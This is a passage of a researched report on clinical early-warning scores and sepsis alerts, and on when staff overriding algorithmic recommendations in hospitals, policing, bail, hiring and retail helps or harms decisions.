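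In the five months after COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the previous two years had predicted 11.4%, and Boussina and colleagues conclude that the alerts saved 22 lives. However, the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, and compared with that rate the gain would be about nine lives. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. Some rise was likely, because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

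Having nurses filter alerts can delay treatment. Boussina and colleagues looked at how long patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics. For a typical 80-year-old man, the expected wait was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Everyone in this analysis turned out to have sepsis, so the second answer was wrong in hindsight, and it also muted the alert for eight hours. But part of the delay must come from the patients themselves, since someone with no fever or obvious source of infection would probably have waited longer under any system. The study did not examine patients without sepsis, who had accounted for about four in five alerts in earlier tests. We therefore can't tell from it how many needless antibiotics the nurses prevented by dismissing alerts, or how many they caused by passing them on.

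At Johns Hopkins, nurses can see alerts from the sepsis system, TREWS, and enter their own assessment, but a physician or another clinician with prescribing authority has to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Most systems without dedicated staff get a response to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

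Clinicians responded to a high proportion of alerts, but they confirmed 38% of those they evaluated (roughly 10,700) and dismissed or paused the other 17,400. The 38% is not quite a positive predictive value, because clinicians had just seen the alert when they made the diagnosis and it may have influenced them.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. The physicians felt that the diagnosis was still theirs to make. They didn't much mind not understanding the model's calculations, but they wanted to be able to check an alert against the patient in front of them. At their request, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. This sacrificed some early warning so that physicians could verify the alerts. Clinicians could also ask for changes to the alert's sensitivity, and this influence may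 have helped adoption as much as the choice of recipient did.

A separate study by Adams and colleagues (2022) found that patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than the others. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm promptly, and that choice could create a difference even if the alerts were useless. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them will die, while another 100 have sepsis that is hard to recognise and 20% of them will die. If clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the others, 16 of the 120 promptly confirmed patients will die (13%), compared with 14 of the remaining 80 (18%).

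The study adjusted for measured differences between patients, but medical records may not show how obvious a case looked at the bedside. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

### What the randomised trials add

A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random whose staff see the score. The largest recent one, the CONCERN trial (2025), covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the units that used the score died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

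Unlike the other systems, CONCERN analyses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, which can change when a nurse is worried and checks a patient more often. It shows the resulting score to the whole care team in the electronic record. A nurse at Duke had to phone a physician and defend a result that came from software, whereas CONCERN's score in effect showed physicians the nurses' own concern.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that patients in the CONCERN units had more unexpected transfers to intensive care, even though their risk of dying was lower. Earlier recognition of deterioration could produce that pattern. This possibility is a reason for caution about Stanford's result, because the study there counted every such transfer as a failure.

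Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials. They left CONCERN out of their main analysis because it mixed intensive care units with ordinary wards. The six trials in their analysis of deaths included 13,716 observations and did not establish that any kind of system saves lives. For predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. Simpler rule-based alerts had an odds ratio of 0.91, also with a wide range. Adding SCREEN, a trial that followed in-hospital deaths for up to 90 days, lowered the odds ratio for these alerts to 0.86 and narrowed the range, but did not exclude harm.

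Trials of this kind compare a score with no score, so even perfect ones would not show who should receive the alert. To compare recipients, a hospital would have to run one model at one threshold and randomly assign wards to send alerts either to the bedside nurse or to the rapid response team. Yin and colleagues grouped the trials by technology rather than by recipient, though they suspect that unclear responsibility for acting on an alert may explain some of the failures.

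Staff can also undo the randomisation. In the CoMET trial, only some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk. Clinicians tended to move the patients who seemed sickest into those beds, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

### Why the death rates can't rank the designs

The table sets out who holds which right in each deployment, along with the deaths reported.

| Deployment | First alert goes to | Who can stop it there | Who orders treatment | Deaths reported |
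|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas (2026) | Rapid response team | The team | A clinician on the team or the patient's physician | High-risk patients: 23.1% before, 18.6% after |
| CONCERN (2025) | Care team, through the record | Nobody; each person decides whether to act | The patient's physician | All patients: 0.95% without, 0.55% with |
| Stanford (2024) | Nurse and physician together | Neither alone | The physician | Patients near the threshold: no clear change |
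| San Diego (2024) | Emergency nurse | The nurse | The emergency physician | Sepsis patients: 11.4% expected, 9.5% observed |
| Johns Hopkins (2022) | Treating clinicians | A clinician who can prescribe | The same clinician | Lower among patients with promptly confirmed alerts |
| Kaiser (2020) | Remote nurse | Unclear; two nurses review it together | The patient's physician | Patients over the threshold: 20.4% without, 15.8% with |
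| Duke | Rapid response nurse | The nurse, or the physician on the phone | The emergency physician | None reported by January 2024 |

The mortality reductions in the last column don't show which design works best, because they cover different groups of patients and different time periods. The Kaiser and RWJBarnabas figures cover patients the software had flagged as high-risk. The San Diego figure covers everyone with sepsis, whether or not a nurse saw an alert about them, and the CONCERN figure covers every patient in its units. Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days of the alert, including after patients went home, while RWJBarnabas and San Diego counted only deaths in hospital.

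The hospitals also changed more than who received the alert. Kaiser standardised the staffing of its response teams and added procedures for palliative care. San Diego spent about six months preparing its nurses and revising the alert with them, and RWJBarnabas trained its clinicians before the launch. A hospital that copied only the choice of recipient from any of these programmes would have little reason to expect the published result.

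The studies show that several ways of routing alerts can work. Nurses in San Diego and physicians at Johns Hopkins both answered about nine in ten alerts. In both deployments, the staff who would answer the alerts helped prepare for them and then had a definite set of answers to choose from.

### A weak score with good results

The accuracy of the score does not explain which programmes reported fewer deaths. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. The Epic index that RWJBarnabas and Stanford use came fifth. Given one patient who would soon deteriorate and one who would not, it gave the deteriorating patient the higher risk score about 81% of the time. The figure was about 90% for eCART, the best of the six, and 83% for the National Early Warning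 Score, which a nurse can work out with pen and paper.

Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so its first place calls for some caution. But their involvement doesn't explain why the Epic index ranked below a pen-and-paper score in which they had no such stake. At comparable high-risk thresholds, 14.5% of the Epic index's warnings were correct, the lowest share among the six scores, compared with 23.3% of eCART's.

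Deaths still fell at RWJBarnabas. The training and the other changes may explain most of the drop. Alternatively, even a mediocre score may help if it directs a skilled team to a few patients whom the ward would have overlooked. Kaiser's model had similar accuracy in its own hospitals, at about 82%. A better score might have saved more lives at either organisation or wasted less of the teams' time, but neither study tested one.

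Texting a team that can come at once may also have suited the Epic index, which gives little warning. At the high-risk threshold, its median warning before a patient deteriorated was only one hour, counting missed patients as zero, compared with eleven hours for eCART. RWJBarnabas set a higher threshold, which would tend to shorten the warning further. Kaiser's alerts cover the next 12 hours and don't require an immediate response, so two nurses have time to review the record before anyone calls the physician. If a hospital used Kaiser's chain of calls with a one-hour warning, the patient could easily be in intensive care before the physician was reached.

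## What counts as an override

An override is a deliberate decision not to do what a score, or the rule attached to it, calls for, or to do more than it calls for. The person must know about the output, and the output must call for a specific action. A San Diego nurse who answers a sepsis alert by reporting no suspected infection has overridden it, but a nurse who never saw the alert has not, even though the patient may wait just as long for treatment.

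The last two conditions exclude some delays. At UC Davis, a slow response to the chest sensor could not be an override, because the hospital had not set a pace for responding. A physician who pauses an alert until the blood results arrive has not overridden it either, unless the protocol sets a deadline and the physician knowingly lets it pass. Without a deadline, there is no clear point at which a long pause becomes a refusal.

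Staff can also disagree with a score and still do the task it prompts. A nurse may think a high score is absurd for a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch, but check the patient anyway. This counts as compliance. The nurse's objection would be useful to whoever maintains the model, but most alert screens have no place to record it.

A nurse can't override a score without knowing that it exists, so a nurse who is told only to start fluids, and refuses, is refusing an order. Adam Hart's case is borderline. He also refused an order, but he knew that the alert was the reason for it. If the charge nurse had already acknowledged the flag on screen, though, the software would have recorded compliance, and Hart's refusal would not appear in any count of overrides.

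The override rate depends on which responses count as overrides. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians dismissed or paused about 17,400 of 31,591 sepsis alerts and left about 3,500 more unanswered. The rate is 55% if dismissals and pauses count, 66% if unanswered alerts also count, and below 55% if only dismissals count.

### What staff override, and in which direction

Staff can override the score, the recommended action, the threshold or the whole system. In each case, they can do either more or less than the system recommends.

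| Object | Doing less | Doing more |
|---|---|---|
| The score | A clinician changes a patient's risk level from high to medium | A police officer changes a risk level from low to medium |
| The recommended action | A nurse withholds the fluids but leaves the alert standing | A physician sends a patient to intensive care when the protocol asks only for a bedside check |
| The threshold | A ward responds only to scores above 70, although the rule says 60 | The ward responds to every score above 50 |
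| The whole system | A manager switches it off | Staff examine every patient in full, whatever the score |

Overriding the score changes everything that depends on it, including what the next shift reads, while overriding only the action leaves the warning in place for other people. Hart needed to override only the action. If a system only lets staff dismiss the alert, a nurse in his position has to deny that the patient has sepsis to stop the fluids, and the dismissal may then mute later alerts about a patient who is septic.

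Overrides of the threshold or the system affect every patient, so organisations usually reserve them for a committee or an executive. Process plants similarly require a written permit before anyone disables a protective function. But staff can override the threshold informally. A nurse who has stopped responding to scores below 70 has raised the threshold without authority. In the log, this looks like many separate decisions about individual patients.

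### Rules that allow departure in one direction only

A one-way override lets staff depart from the score in one direction, usually towards more protection. The standard example is VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level. Under the protocols in force before 2025, the officer could raise that level but not lower it.

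The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the interior ministry's guide for officers, describes the estimate as an aid to the professional's decision. But the estimate also constrained officers who thought the level too high, because each level carries compulsory protective measures.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out a new protocol, which replaced the 2019 one on 30 June 2025. It keeps compulsory measures for each level. Its preamble lists the main changes but doesn't address whether officers may still only raise a level, so the one-way rule is best treated as a feature of the earlier protocols. Under both, a case can move to a lower level after a fresh assessment, which produces a new score rather than overriding the old one.

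The usual argument for a one-way rule is that the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. Suppose that protection always works, and that leaving a woman unprotected who is then attacked is 20 times as bad as protecting a woman who didn't need it. If officers lower the level in 100 cases and are right in 90, they avoid 90 units of harm from needless protection, but their ten mistakes cause 200. If they raise the level in another 100 cases and are right in only ten, they prevent 200 units of harm and cause 90. With these values, raising a level is worthwhile if officers are right more than about 5% of the time, but lowering one is worthwhile only if they are right more than about 95% of the time.

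The argument is weaker than it looks, because whoever sets the thresholds can already account for the unequal harm. If the software assigns a medium level to women whose risk is quite small, that harm has been counted once, and an officer with good information could reasonably move the level either way. A one-way rule therefore needs a further reason to distrust reductions. One plausible reason is that an overstretched police unit reduces its own work each time it lowers a case's level. Another is that a frightened woman may play down the danger when she talks to an officer.

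What people learn in person can justify a reduction as well as an increase. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital for whom a rapid response team had already been called. It compared the National Early Warning Score with eight signs that staff can observe without equipment, such as laboured breathing, cold skin and jaundice. Given one patient who died within 24 hours and one who didn't, the eight signs correctly identified the patient who died 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the score.

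A shorter list of four signs helped identify patients at both high and low risk. Of 857 patients with at least two of the signs, 116 died within a day. Of 520 patients with none of them, two died, even though 93% of all patients in the study had scores of 5 or more, a level associated with a need for urgent attention. Sebat and colleagues tested their model on the same patients they used to fit it, which overstates its accuracy, and the score was less able to distinguish between patients because nearly all of them were very ill. Still, staff who looked at these patients had grounds to worry less about some of them, and a one-way rule would have prevented anyone from acting on that.

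Extra protection also takes police time. The Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) counted 104,770 active cases at the end of October 2025. Of these, 89,006 were at low risk, 14,753 at medium, 988 at high and 23 at extreme. If officers raised just 5% of the low-risk cases by one level, the medium group would grow by about 4,450 cases, or 30%. Unless the police got more staff, women already at medium risk would receive less attention, so a needless increase would do more harm than the example assumed.

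A woman wrongly left at the low level loses police attention and the chance of an automatic recommendation for further expert assessment. According to the Ministerio del Interior, VioGén produces this document, addressed to the judge and prosecutor, only for some cases at medium risk or above.

In medicine, extra treatment can harm the patient it is meant to protect. A one-way rule that let staff do more than the sepsis protocol required, but never less, would have obliged Hart to give the fluids. Such rules are easier to defend when the extra action is a visit, a phone call or a second opinion than when it is a treatment.

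### Martha's Rule

England has adopted the safer kind of one-way rule, which lets relatives request a review but not cancel one that a high score has triggered. Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after staff failed to act on her family's concerns. Patients, relatives and carers who think that a patient is getting worse and that staff aren't responding can call for an urgent review by a different team, whatever the patient's score. Staff can do the same, and hospitals are meant to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. In Hohfeld's terms, relatives previously had only a liberty to ask for a review and now have something close to a claim to one, though they can't demand a particular treatment.

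People made more than 19,000 calls under Martha's Rule between its start in September 2024 and the end of July 2026 (Healthcare Today, *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es*, 2026). The 1,678 calls in July were the highest monthly total. The government extended the rule to maternity services in June (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026), and emergency departments are to follow by March 2028. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

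NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives more detailed figures, up to March 2026. It reports 13,481 calls, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. About a third of all calls (4,336) concerned acute deterioration. These made up 60% of calls from staff, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients. Most of the rest were about other clinical problems, such as delayed tests, or about poor communication.

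Since June 2025, hospitals have also recorded what the patient's early warning score was before the call. Of 2,255 deterioration calls with an earlier score on record, 1,816 (81%) were about patients whose score would not have triggered a review. The figures don't show how many of these callers knew the score and were deliberately overriding it. In 1,248 of the 1,816 calls, the patient was moved to more specialised care or had some other change in treatment.

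In the other 439 calls, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, so the callers weren't overriding it. They were asking for the response that should have followed, or for more than the ward had provided. The same phone line therefore corrects for scores that miss a sick patient and for wards that don't act on a score.

The figures show that reviewers often found something worth changing in the treatment of patients whose scores had raised no alarm, but it would be wrong to conclude that early warning scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. Staff usually respond to a high score without anyone having to phone, so those patients seldom appear in the data. A change in treatment also doesn't prove that the patient would otherwise have come to harm. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration.

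The right to call hasn't overwhelmed hospitals. The hospital sites that reported received 1,180 calls in March 2026, an average of between five and six each, in a country with about 1.5 million admissions a month. But some wards had not yet introduced the scheme, and the number may be low partly because patients and relatives find it hard to challenge staff.

For *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* (2026), McKinney, Fitzsimons and colleagues interviewed 12 patients, 11 relatives and 32 staff at two Irish hospitals in 2019, before either hospital had such a scheme. Some patients and relatives felt that staff had disregarded them, especially when the patient's vital signs were normal. A score gives the least warning in those cases, and a relative's knowledge could add the most. Many were also afraid of overstepping their role,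 and one relative hadn't known there was anyone to ask besides the nurse on duty.

### What it costs to disagree

Many organisations permit overrides but set conditions on them. The most common is a typed reason, which slows the decision down and leaves a record, though staff soon learn which phrase will be accepted. Another is a second signature, which brings in another person's judgement. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a supervisor must approve setting aside the highest child-welfare scores. But if the only person who can sign is busy with another emergency, staff in effect cannot override the score. A third is a time limit, after which the override lapses. In San Diego, a dismissed sepsis alert can return after eight hours. This protects patients whose condition changes, but it means asking staff the same question again.

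Each of these can be sensible, but often only one answer creates extra work for staff. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials reportedly had to explain in writing if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. Privacy International argued that this would encourage officials to rubber-stamp the results. The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules to put work in order and that an official reviews every recommendation.

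Suppose an official handles 60 cases a day, disagrees with the software in 12 of them, and must spend five minutes explaining each disagreement. Disagreeing then takes an hour a day. The official will probably still write the explanation when the recommendation is plainly wrong, but accepting is easier when the case is doubtful. This may improve decisions if the software is better than the official at doubtful cases, but the requirement encourages acceptance even if the software is worse. It also makes the record of accepted recommendations unreliable as evidence of agreement, because some officials may have accepted only to avoid writing an explanation.

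The IPIC and VioGén rules are both lopsided. Spain's VioGén rule favoured protecting the woman, even against the software's assessment, while Britain's IPIC form favoured whatever the software recommended, whether that was to pursue a case or leave it alone. VioGén's rule can be defended on the ground that failing to protect a woman does more harm than protecting her unnecessarily. Defending IPIC's would require showing that wrongly rejecting a recommendation generally does more harm than wrongly accepting one, and in immigration enforcement a wrongly accepted recommendation can have very serious consequences for the person concerned.

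Nurses on most wards with a rapid response team may call it on their own judgement, and the policy requires nothing further of them. But *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) describes a body of research in which nurses feared criticism or a reprimand for calling the team unnecessarily. When a change in the patient was subtle, some looked for further justification first. A hospital's culture could thus discourage staff from doing more than the score calls for, even if its rules let them do so without conditions.

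### Why an override rate says little by itself

Hospitals often track the share of alerts that staff override, and a high figure tends to alarm managers. The longest record of overrides comes from medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, a drug interaction or a dose that is too high. Most of these alerts follow simple rules rather than a risk score, but the prescriber faces a similar choice. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They added that many of these overrides may have been justified.

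The example of 1,000 ward patients shows why. The sepsis score produced 114 alerts, of which 16 were true. Staff who judged every patient perfectly would override the other 98, or 86%. If staff at a second hospital also overrode 98 alerts but chose them at random, they would act on only about two of the 16 true cases and miss the other 14. Both hospitals would report the same override rate. A third hospital that overrode nothing would report perfect compliance with the score, but it would treat 98 people for a condition they didn't have.

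Someone has to examine the overrides to tell these hospitals apart. Nanji and colleagues did so in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), which covered 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode about half of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function, so the two would look the same on a manager's dashboard. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

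*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020), a later review, found the same spread across hospitals. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Some of that variation must come from the reviewers, who apply different criteria and usually work from the patient's record. A prescriber who overrode an alert because of something the patient said, but didn't write it down, may look careless.

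Reviewing overrides also misses the alerts that staff accepted but should have refused, such as when they followed a sepsis alert and gave fluids to a patient on dialysis. It also misses nearly all the cases where staff did more than the system called for, because they had no alert to dismiss. England can count the 1,816 calls about patients with low scores only because it set up a separate phone line and asked hospitals to record the score.

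## When overriding a score improves decisions

Judging whether an override was worth making means comparing what happened with what would have happened if staff had followed the score. Hospitals rarely make this comparison, so most of the evidence comes from studies of judges deciding on bail, recruiters filling jobs, buyers stocking shops and call workers screening reports of child neglect. In several of these studies, people who overrode the software did worse on average than if they had followed it. Some did better, and the reasons help show which overrides a hospital should want.

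### The professor with a broken leg

The usual argument for overrides comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. A formula might predict with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he broke his leg this morning, nobody would stick with the formula. It ignores broken legs because they are so rare that its data may not include one, but anyone who knows about this one can make a better prediction.

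Meehl offered the example as a concession. Most of his book favours formulas, which had usually predicted at least as well as clinicians in the studies he could find. Those studies covered a narrow range of outcomes: Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's remark that all but one predicted success in training or schooling, recidivism, or recovery from a major psychosis. But clinicians did no better as evidence accumulated. Pollock also quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinician.

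A formula that predicts better than clinicians working alone might still do worse than clinicians who can see its result and correct it. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust considered this possibility in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode it more sparingly might do better than the formula, but nobody had tested the idea properly.

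The argument for discretion therefore depends on staff knowing things the score leaves out, recognizing when those things matter enough to change the decision, and acting on them rather than on noise or prejudice. The professor's doctor easily meets these conditions because a broken leg is plain to see and rules out most trips to the cinema, but very few bedside findings are that decisive.

### How strong the evidence must be

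Suppose that treating a patient who has sepsis does *b* units of good, and that treating a patient who doesn't have it does *c* units of harm. If the probability of sepsis is *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a correct treatment does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, then *b* is 9, *c* is 1 and the cut-off is 10%. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, 16 of the 114 alerts were true, or 14%. That is above the cut-off, so a nurse who knows nothing about a patient except the alert should start treatment, even though most patients with alerts won't need it. Treating all 114 does 144 units of good and 98 of harm, a net gain of 46.

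Suppose the nurse checks each patient for a reassuring sign, which turns up in 3 of the 16 patients with sepsis and 61 of the 98 without it. Statisticians measure the strength of such a sign by its likelihood ratio, which is its rate among people with the condition divided by its rate among people without it. Here that is 19% divided by 62%, or 0.3. Only 3 of the 64 patients with the sign have sepsis, so their probability of sepsis drops from 14% to about 5%. That is below the cut-off, so the nurse should override the alert. Overriding it for all 64 spares 61 people a needless treatment but deprives three of a useful one, for a net gain of 34 units.

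The same sign would not justify an override if the alert were more reliable. The table shows how strong a nurse's evidence would need to be at different starting probabilities, using the same 10% cut-off.

| Probability of sepsis given the alert | To justify withholding treatment, the sign must be more common in patients without sepsis by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 9 |
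| 80% | 36 |

The sign in the example is 3.3 times as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it. That is enough to justify overriding an alert when 14% of alerts are true, but not when 30% are. A score like Epic's isn't a probability, so a hospital that wants staff to override it sensibly would have to tell them what share of alerts are true at each score level.

The cut-off also applies to a whole set of overrides, which does more good than harm only if fewer than 10% of the overridden alerts were true cases. Suppose the nurse, encouraged by those 64 good overrides, starts to trust meaningless reassuring signs and overrides another 20 alerts, in effect chosen at random from the remaining 50. About five of those 20 patients have sepsis. The extra overrides lose about 32 units, nearly everything the good ones gained. The nurse's overall rate is still just below the cut-off,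 with 9.8% of the 84 overridden alerts being true. A manager who looked only at the average would not see that the last 20 overrides did harm.

Adam Hart's objection was about the value of the fluids, not the probability of sepsis. If kidney failure reduces the benefit of two litres of fluid from 9 units to 4 and increases the harm from 1 to 4, the cut-off rises to 50%, and an alert that is right 14% of the time no longer justifies giving the fluids.

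The rule also applies when staff do more than a score indicates. Of the 886 patients without an alert, 4 had sepsis. To justify treating one of these patients, a nurse would need a worrying sign about 25 times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it. Suppose instead that the action is only a visit from another team, and that finding a true case does 99 times as much good as a wasted visit does harm. The cut-off then falls to 1%, and a sign slightly more than twice as common in patients with sepsis would be enough. This helps explain why Martha's Rule lets relatives call for a review but not demand a treatment.

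### Staff who could see that the score was wrong

The clearest field evidence that staff can improve on a score comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear what the caller says and can look up hundreds of items in public records about the family. Because nobody can weigh hundreds of items during a call, the county introduced a tool that condenses the records into one score for the likelihood of a bad outcome in the following months. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) reports that county guidelines strongly encouraged workers to send the highest-scoring cases for investigation.

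For a time, the tool displayed wrong scores because it miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that workers could still see the correct history in the county's data systems. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. Workers also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation because of what they had heard on the call or knew from experience.

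Discretion succeeded here, but the conditions were favourable. The fault affected facts that workers could look up, so a careful worker could notice that a family with a long history had an oddly low score. The result doesn't show that workers would have improved on a correctly calculated score. It also compares rates, and workers may have missed some wrong scores because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it. Staff need access to the records to catch such errors. If the county had replaced the records with the score, as a simpler screen would have done, workers would have had nothing to check it against.

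A car-parts retailer used software to recommend which products to withdraw from its shops, but the merchants who manage the product range could decide to keep them. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested these overrides in a field experiment. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of shops and the merchant's decision in the rest. This is a stronger design than comparing merchants who override often with those who don't, because each product received both treatments at the same time.

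When merchants overrode software's recommendations about which car parts to stock, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models are about to need it. For an old part, the sales figures already reflect most of what the merchant knows, and the merchant may keep it in stock mostly out of habit.

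The retailer could turn this result into a rule, because it knows which products are new before anyone overrides the software. It could let merchants override the software on growing products and require them to follow it on the rest. A hospital could similarly give staff more freedom to override the score for kinds of patients who were rare in the model's training data, if it can identify them.

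### Judges who add noise

Bail judges provide the most detailed test of whether people can tell useful knowledge from distraction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

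A judge who releases more people will see more of them rearrested, even if she chooses well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested had she released the 80 with the lowest scores. Any difference then comes from whom the judge picked, not how lenient she was.

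Some of those 80 were in jail, where they couldn't miss a hearing or commit a new offence outside. The researchers got round this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all of the low scorers and others released fewer. The researchers used the change in the misconduct rate from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what the rate would have been if everyone below a given score had been released.

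On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct (missing court or facing a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of them made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a second model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges made better decisions than the model imitating them, so the other information they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than the model imitating them, and would have improved by applying their own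 habits consistently.

Some of the noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the defendant's report, which predict more. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct. Similarly, a nurse who missed a septic patient last week may override fewer alerts this week, even though this week's patients are no sicker.

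Even researchers find it hard to say in advance which impressions are useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and separate the facts that no tool records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. But a judge can hardly detect remorse except through demeanour. Two judges may therefore disagree about whether the same look is evidence of remorse, and neither can easily tell who is right.

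There are two reasons not to apply the 90% figure directly to nurses. First, these judges had far less chance to learn something new than a nurse who examines a patient. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes. Second, the algorithm was good at predicting the one thing the judges were legally required to consider, whereas a sepsis alert that is wrong six times out of seven gives nurses more errors to correct.

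Giving discretion only to the best judges is difficult because, even with more than three years of data, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A hospital with far fewer overrides per nurse would find it even harder to rank its staff this way.

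### Recruiters who passed over better applicants

Employers have the advantage of seeing how long a new hire stays. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and the firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but did not require them to. The firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

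The study counted an exception each time a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one from the same pool, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. It covered 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed in their jobs for 6% to 7% less time.

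This pattern alone doesn't prove that the exceptions were mistakes. A recruiter in a town with plenty of other jobs might hire yellow applicants only because the green ones had turned her down, and the firms' data couldn't show this because it didn't include job offers. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, and when they kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. A recruiter's first few exceptions could also be good and only the later ones bad, as with the nurse who overrode 20 alerts too many.

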